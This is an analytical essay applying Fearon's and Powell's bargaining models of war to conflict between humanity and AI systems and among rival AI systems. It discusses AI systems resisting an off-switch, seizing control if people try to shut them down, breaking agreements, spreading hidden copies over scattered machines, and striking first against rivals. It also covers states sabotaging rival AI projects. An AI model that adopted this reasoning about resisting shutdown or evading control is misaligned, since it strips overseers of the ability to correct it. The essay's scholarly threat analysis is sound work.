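War destroys things, so there is usually some division of the stakes that both sides would prefer to fighting. James Fearon (1995) argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that an explanation of war therefore has to show why states fail to agree on such a division, not just that nothing stops them from using force.

Suppose the two sides dispute 100 units and a war would destroy 20 of them. At m = 2, the larger side expects about 68 units from fighting today and the smaller side about 12. Both would do better under any agreement that gives the larger side between 68 and 88. But once the smaller side has caught up, it can expect 40 units from a war, so the larger side can keep at most 60, which is less than it expects from fighting today. The smaller side could promise never to ask for more, but it would have no reason to keep that promise later. This is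 a commitment problem. An attack meant to stop a rival from growing stronger is called a preventive war.

How much the balance of power can shift before a deal becomes impossible depends on what war destroys. Let q be the smaller side's chance of winning now and q′ its chance after the shift. Let d be the fraction of the stakes that war destroys, and δ the fraction of their total value that arrives after the shift. An attack now gives the larger side (1 − q)(1 − d) of the total. If it waits, the most it can hope for is everything except what the smaller side could later secure by force, which is 1 − δq′(1 − d). It does better by attacking if

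(1 − d)(δq′ − q) > d.

The left-hand side is the increase in what the smaller party can get by fighting, and the right-hand side is what the two parties save by not fighting. *The Inefficient Use of Power* (Powell 2004) gives a more general version, called the inefficiency condition. When it holds, every equilibrium is inefficient. Powell finds the same mechanism behind revolutions, civil wars and high public debt.

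If nearly all the value comes after the shift, δ is close to 1, and the larger side in the example attacks unless war would destroy at least 26 percent of the stakes. If the larger side looks ahead to month 24, when its rival would win three times out of four, the threshold rises to 37 percent.

A deal is easier to reach when the shift is slower, because the smaller side can hand over more income before it catches up. With d at 0.2, a deal is possible only if at least 19 percent of the total value arrives in the first 14.7 months. Growth makes that hard, because more of the income comes later. If income is proportional to capability, the three years after the sides draw level would account for 85 percent of the total and the period before for only 15 percent, even if both sides stopped growing once they were level.

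Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that a large, rapid shift in power also explains disputes over something that affects future strength, such as the Golan Heights in the 1967 war, and preemptive attacks, where whoever strikes first has an advantage. Suppose two equal coalitions dispute 100 units, fighting destroys 20 of them, and striking first doubles a side's odds. Each side would win the remaining 80 units two thirds of the time if it struck first, so it could expect about 53. No division of the 100 units gives both sides that much, so no deal satisfies both, even though neither is growing faster.

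Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that this theory explains how a war begins but not how fighting removes the war's cause. If the larger side attacks and fails to cripple its rival, the rival can keep growing as before. Preventive war therefore makes sense only if the attack changes the future balance, which winning one battle may not do.

### Bargains between people and AI systems

The philosopher Goldstein (2025) applies the bargaining model to people and AI in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* He considers systems whose goals conflict with ours and whose power roughly matches humanity's, since much weaker systems would pose little danger and much stronger ones would not need to bargain. He thinks war between such systems and humanity is fairly likely even if both sides act rationally.

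Goldstein's main reason is that humanity would expect AI systems to keep getting stronger. They improve predictably with more data and computing power, they sometimes acquire new abilities suddenly, and they may start to improve themselves. Sudden gains worry him most, because Fearon has argued that rational parties may still be able to bargain when power shifts continuously. Goldstein's historical examples include Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor and Germany's entry into war in 1914, which some scholars think was meant to stop Russia's rise.

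Two of the most likely subjects of negotiation between people and an AI system would change the balance of power between them. The system might want the right to improve itself, and people might want a switch that turns it off. A compromise that allows limited self-improvement would shift some power to the system, and accepting an off-switch would weaken the system in every later negotiation. The dispute over the Golan Heights is similar, because holding that high ground gives a military advantage.

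Disagreement about who would win can also prevent a deal. If war destroys a fifth of the stakes, no bargain satisfies both sides when their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 125 percent. Goldstein expects such disagreement because AI abilities are hard to measure and there is no record of earlier wars between people and AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, make a similar point about rival states, which cannot count AI capability the way they count missiles. They add that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

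*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models the problem as a game in which people either trust an AI system or try to shut it down, and the system either cooperates or tries to seize control. The game can have both a peaceful equilibrium and a violent one, so a system that prefers to cooperate when people trust it may still attack if it expects them to try to shut it down.

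A commenter on the forum post introducing Goldstein's paper objected that the analysis assumes an AI that can negotiate. The commenter had always pictured an AI disaster as more like a hurricane or an asteroid, which nobody can bargain with. Goldstein partly answers this objection by considering only systems of roughly human power, but a fast-growing system might stay in that range only briefly.

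Another reply concerns enforcement. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that people keep some agreements out of a sense of honor, even after the other party can do nothing more for them. An AI could get the practical benefits of cooperation without that sense. If so, it would keep an agreement only while it benefited. Powell's argument assumes that every party, whatever its character, breaks a promise when it benefits from doing so. A sense of honor would be one way to escape this problem, but the reply gives reasons not to count on AIs having one.

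A rising side that intends to show restraint would have to prove it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could assure rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Public promises create a penalty for breaking them, but the penalty would have to outweigh everything an aggressive government could gain by waiting and then breaking its promise. A government's aims can also change once it has the power to act on them. Patell and Guest therefore consider steps that would make it very difficult or impossible for the United States to attack rivals in this way, though some of these steps depend on technology that does not exist.

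They are more hopeful about realistic cases, in which rivals are uncertain. A rival may doubt that AI can give anyone such dominance, that the United States will get it first, or that the United States would use it to destroy its rivals. If the rival gives each of these a 50% chance, assuming the previous ones are true, it puts the chance of all three at only one in eight. A modest reassurance might then be enough to prevent an attack.

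### Head starts, attacks and defenses

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask whether one powerful AI system would defeat all the others. Their Lag-Attack-Defense model has two systems, one with a head start. Both take the same time to develop until they are free to act and can plan an attack or a defense. A completed defense always works, and an attack permanently disables a rival that doesn't have one.

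If T is the shared time of development, the first system can attack at time T + attack time. The second can complete its defense at head start + T + defense time. T appears in both, so it drops out, and the first system wins if

attack time < head start + defense time.

A defender that works exactly as fast as the attacker therefore loses if it has any head start to make up.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein calculate the probability of a single winner by treating the head start, the attack time and the defense time as normally distributed. In one illustration, these average 60, 6 and 3 units of time, and the leader almost certainly wins. In another, they average 15, 30 and 3, and the probability is about 0.003. The second result depends heavily on how confident one is about the times. The standard deviations of the head start and the attack time are both 3, and if they were 10, the probability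 would be about 0.20.

The rest of the draft relaxes some assumptions. If systems can choose whether to attack, the leader weighs the possible victory or failure against remaining at peace. Suppose it values victory at 100 and peace at 60. If it values failure at 50, it attacks when its chance of victory exceeds 20 percent. If it values failure at 0, that chance must exceed 60 percent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that leaders will almost always attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty.

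The draft also finds that a system is less likely to attack if it does not know whether it is ahead, or if it has many rivals. A leader with a 90 percent chance of beating each of five independent rivals has only a 59 percent chance of beating them all. The draft therefore recommends keeping AI systems uncertain about their rivals' capabilities, while Goldstein's other paper recommends measuring capabilities better. The recommendations conflict because the draft assumes that the systems cannot bargain. Uncertainty may discourage an attack, but it also makes a deal harder to reach.

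They doubt that AI systems would bargain because the leader could take a concession and attack later anyway. They argue that if capability grows at least linearly, the leader's chance of winning stays the same or rises. This is true in the difference form but not always in the ratio form. Suppose capability grows by one unit a month and the leader is two months ahead. In the ratio form with m = 2, the leader's probability of winning is 0.80 when it has 4 units to its rival's 2, but only 0.59 when it has 12 to 10. The leader then has the same reason to attack early as a declining side, while a follower that survives the first months becomes safer.

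The condition also treats attack and defense times as fixed, although both systems improve while they work. Suppose an attack needs 12 months of work at a system's initial speed, a defense needs 8, and the attacker has a 3-month head start. Without improvement, the defender is ready after 11 months, a month before the attack. If each system's speed doubles every 4 months, the attack takes 6.5 months and the defense 5.0. The defender is then ready after 8.0 months and loses, because faster work shortens the attack and the defense but not the head start.

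Improvement can also help the defender, because an attack prepared against one version of a system may not work against the next. Suppose the defender makes changes at random times, once every three months on average, and any of them would spoil the attack. An attack that takes six months to prepare has a 14 percent chance of still working when it is ready, compared with 72 percent for one that takes a month. The defender gains from frequent changes as long as they do not introduce new flaws as fast as they remove old ones.

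The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a takeoff that starts slowly and then speeds up would tend to widen the gap between rivals. In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, the shape of growth makes no difference, because only the lag, attack and defense times matter. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that it would matter if the chance of victory depended on relative capability, as it does in a contest success function. The finding that shared development time doesn't affect the outcome therefore depends on assuming that an attack either succeeds completely or fails completely.

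That assumption fits a fight in which one flaw gives access to every copy of a system, but it fits less well if the defender has backups or copies on machines the attacker does not know about. The draft also assumes a single round. A leader that attacks, destroys half its rival's copies and reveals its methods may be worse off in the next round than if it had waited.

### Attacking growth instead of forces

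An attack that is not decisive can still delay a faster-growing rival. In the example with 30 units against 70, the ratio of the larger side to the smaller halves every year. Destroying half of the smaller side's units therefore delays the moment when it catches up by a year, and destroying 80 percent delays it by 28 months. To hold the ratio steady, the larger side would have to halve its rival's force every year.

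Slowing the rival's growth can be more effective. If the smaller side's doubling time rises from 4 months to 6, it never catches up. Halting its growth completely for three months delays catching up by nine months, because the larger side keeps growing in the meantime.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases a theory of deterrence between states on this kind of attack. The theory is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might secretly corrupt its training runs, openly attack its computers or, in the extreme case, bomb its data centers. States that expected this would not make the attempt.

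Hendrycks and colleagues think that AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage and that the major AI powers are already in a position to sabotage each other's. To keep this situation stable, they recommend that states make clear what would provoke each level of response, build data centers far from cities and let rivals see enough to be reassured. A credible threat of sabotage keeps the shift in power small, so under Powell's condition a declining state has less reason to start a war.

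The nuclear comparison breaks down in at least one respect. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calculates how large the prize must be before a nuclear first strike is worthwhile. If π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before it can retaliate, D the damage from retaliation and I the cost of the attempt, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* puts the threshold at

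(I + (1 − π)D) / π.

With D at 100 and I at 5, the prize must exceed 17 to justify a strike that works 90 percent of the time, and 950 to justify one that works 10 percent of the time. A state that can retaliate after an attack is therefore fairly safe. The paper assumes that a state can no longer retaliate once its rival has built a controllable general AI. In that case, sabotage deters only if it comes before the project succeeds, and every state has to watch for the last safe moment to act.

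That assumption may be too strong. Rendall and colleagues report Fearon's argument that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligent opponent, and other analysts' view that espionage would soon erase any lead. If either is right, a state loses much less by missing its chance to sabotage a rival's project.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that sabotage will remain easy. Large AI projects with government support could become very resistant to cyberattacks and other covert interference. The only remaining threat would be a missile attack, which they consider dangerously unstable. The added security would itself shift power, and a rival that expected to lose its ability to sabotage a project would have a reason to sabotage it early.

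*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that the scheme requires projects to be secure enough to keep their systems away from criminals and terrorists, yet open enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage them. Governments would also need red lines that others can observe, and the will to act when someone crosses them. The paper also raises the question of whether sabotage could work repeatedly. By the earlier calculation, a state that halts its rival for three months gains nine months, but this only postpones the problem unless the state can do it again.

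Experts disagree about how likely preventive attacks over AI are. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end of the range of estimates and Burdette and colleagues at the low end. Both sides rely mostly on theory and analogy, since no state has openly attacked another to stop it from developing advanced AI.

### What growth does to the paradox of power

In the static model, coalitions with 60 and 40 units each put 25 into fighting at m = 1 and end up with equal incomes. This works for the smaller side only because nothing carries over. Suppose instead that each side kept the units it did not put into fighting, and that these doubled before the next round. If both kept putting in 25 units a round, 60 against 40 would become 70 against 30 and then 90 against 10, so the smaller side would have too few units to put in 25 in the third round.

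Sensible players would adjust. Suppose each side can divide its resources between production, fighting over today's output and investment in growth. Invested units grow by the same factor for both sides and become force in a later fight over a prize that both value at W units today. If both invest I, investing one more unit raises a side's expected winnings by W/(4I) and reduces what it gets of today's output by half a unit. The gain equals the loss at I = W/2. The growth factor does not affect this amount because it multiplies both forces equally.

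Investment leaves less output to fight over, so each side's fighting effort falls from 25 units to 25 − W/4.

| Value of the later prize (W) | Fighting now, each side | Investment, each side | Left for production (larger / smaller) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 0 | 35 / 15 |
| 20 | 20 | 10 | 30 / 10 |
| 60 | 10 | 30 | 20 / 0 |

The two sides remain equal until W reaches 60, when the smaller side runs out of resources. Above 60, the larger side can invest more. If the later prize is valuable enough that both sides put everything into growth, the larger side wins 60 percent of the time and the paradox disappears. Growth lets the larger side turn its surplus into strength instead of output that its rival can share.

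In a fight between AI systems, there would probably be much more to win later than at the start. In the example with 30 units against 70, the two sides' combined capability grows from 100 units to about 760 in 15 months. A smaller side that relied on fighting hard at the start might win a fair share of the initial 100 units but lose most of the 760 that exist later.

The weaker side should still fight early if it is losing ground and cannot get a deal that will last. Suppose it has 40 units against 60, and it doubles every 6 months while the larger side doubles every 4. At m = 2, its chance of winning falls from 0.31 now to 0.10 in a year. It may also want to act before m rises or its rival finds and repairs most of the rival's own flaws, since either would reduce its chance of winning.

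A smaller side that is growing faster should usually wait, but only if it is likely to survive. With 30 units against 70 and m = 2, it wins 16 percent of the time if it fights now and half the time once it has caught up. Suppose striking first would double a side's odds now but make no difference once the two sides are equal. The smaller side wins 27 percent of the time if it strikes now and 8 percent if the larger side strikes first. Waiting is better only if the smaller side has at least a 44 percent chance of catching up without being attacked.

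Hiding can improve the smaller side's chance of catching up before it is attacked, but it can also slow growth. If the smaller side spreads its copies over scattered machines to avoid notice, and its doubling time rises from 4 months to 5, it needs about 37 months to catch up instead of 14.7. Hiding is worthwhile if it makes an attack much less likely over that whole longer period. It also makes a bargain harder, because a rival cannot agree on how to share power with an opponent whose strength it does not know.

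Rising states have not always waited to grow stronger before going to war. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, note that Fearon's and Powell's models predict that rising states will keep the peace while their power grows, yet Germany and Japan were weak, rising states when they went to war in the 1930s and 1940s. They point out that earlier theories take growth as given. A state might attack while it is still weak if it expects a stronger rival to cut off the growth it was relying on. The threat of sabotage could have the same effect on a growing AI coalition.

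### When a stronger offense makes both sides better off

According to Bressler and colleagues, easier attack makes war more likely, but welfare begins to rise again once attack is easy enough.

As attack gets easier in the model, each state must spend more on arms to deter the other. When it gets easier still, deterrence fails and war follows. Beyond that point, making attack even easier shortens wars, because fewer of them turn into stalemates. It also reduces arms spending, because attacking first matters more than having a slightly larger army. The worst situation is in the middle of this range, where states are heavily armed and any war that breaks out is long.

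Their single-stage version shows how an expensive peace can lead to war. A state with resources of 1 spends a on arms in every period of peace, while a victor never needs to arm again. The state attacks if its chance of winning exceeds

(γ/2 + δ(1 − a)) / (γ − c + δ(1 + μ)).

γ is the value of the issues in dispute, c is the cost of war, μ is the value of ruling the loser's territory, and δ is now the weight a state gives to the next period compared with this one. With γ at 0.4, c at 0.1, μ at 0.5 and δ at 0.9, a state that spends 10 percent of its resources on arms needs at least a 61 percent chance of winning before it attacks. If it spends 40 percent, it needs at least a 45 percent chance.

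Bressler and colleagues cite Japan's period of warring states, which lasted more than a century while conquest was difficult. The period ended when three successive leaders used new technology and organization to unify the country, and a long peace followed. Bressler and colleagues also warn that leaders have often expected quick victories and got long wars instead, as when Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941 and Iraq invaded Iran in 1980. Uniting by agreement would bring the same savings without a war.

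Two coalitions under OD-scaling might pass through this worst region twice as their investments grew, first as attack became easier and again as defense recovered. Whether a quick war would be better than a long standoff depends on who bears the loss. In the model, a defeated state gets nothing from then on, and the calculation averages its loss with the victor's gain. That average would not describe the outcome for people who depended on an aligned coalition, because they would get only their own side's result.

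Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein consider a world in which each powerful AI system has a 10 percent chance of sharing human values. If one system defeats the rest, there is a 10 percent chance that the winner shares human values, whereas if many systems survive, about a tenth of them will. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer the second outcome, but they accept that a single winner might be safer if the survivors would fight one another indefinitely.
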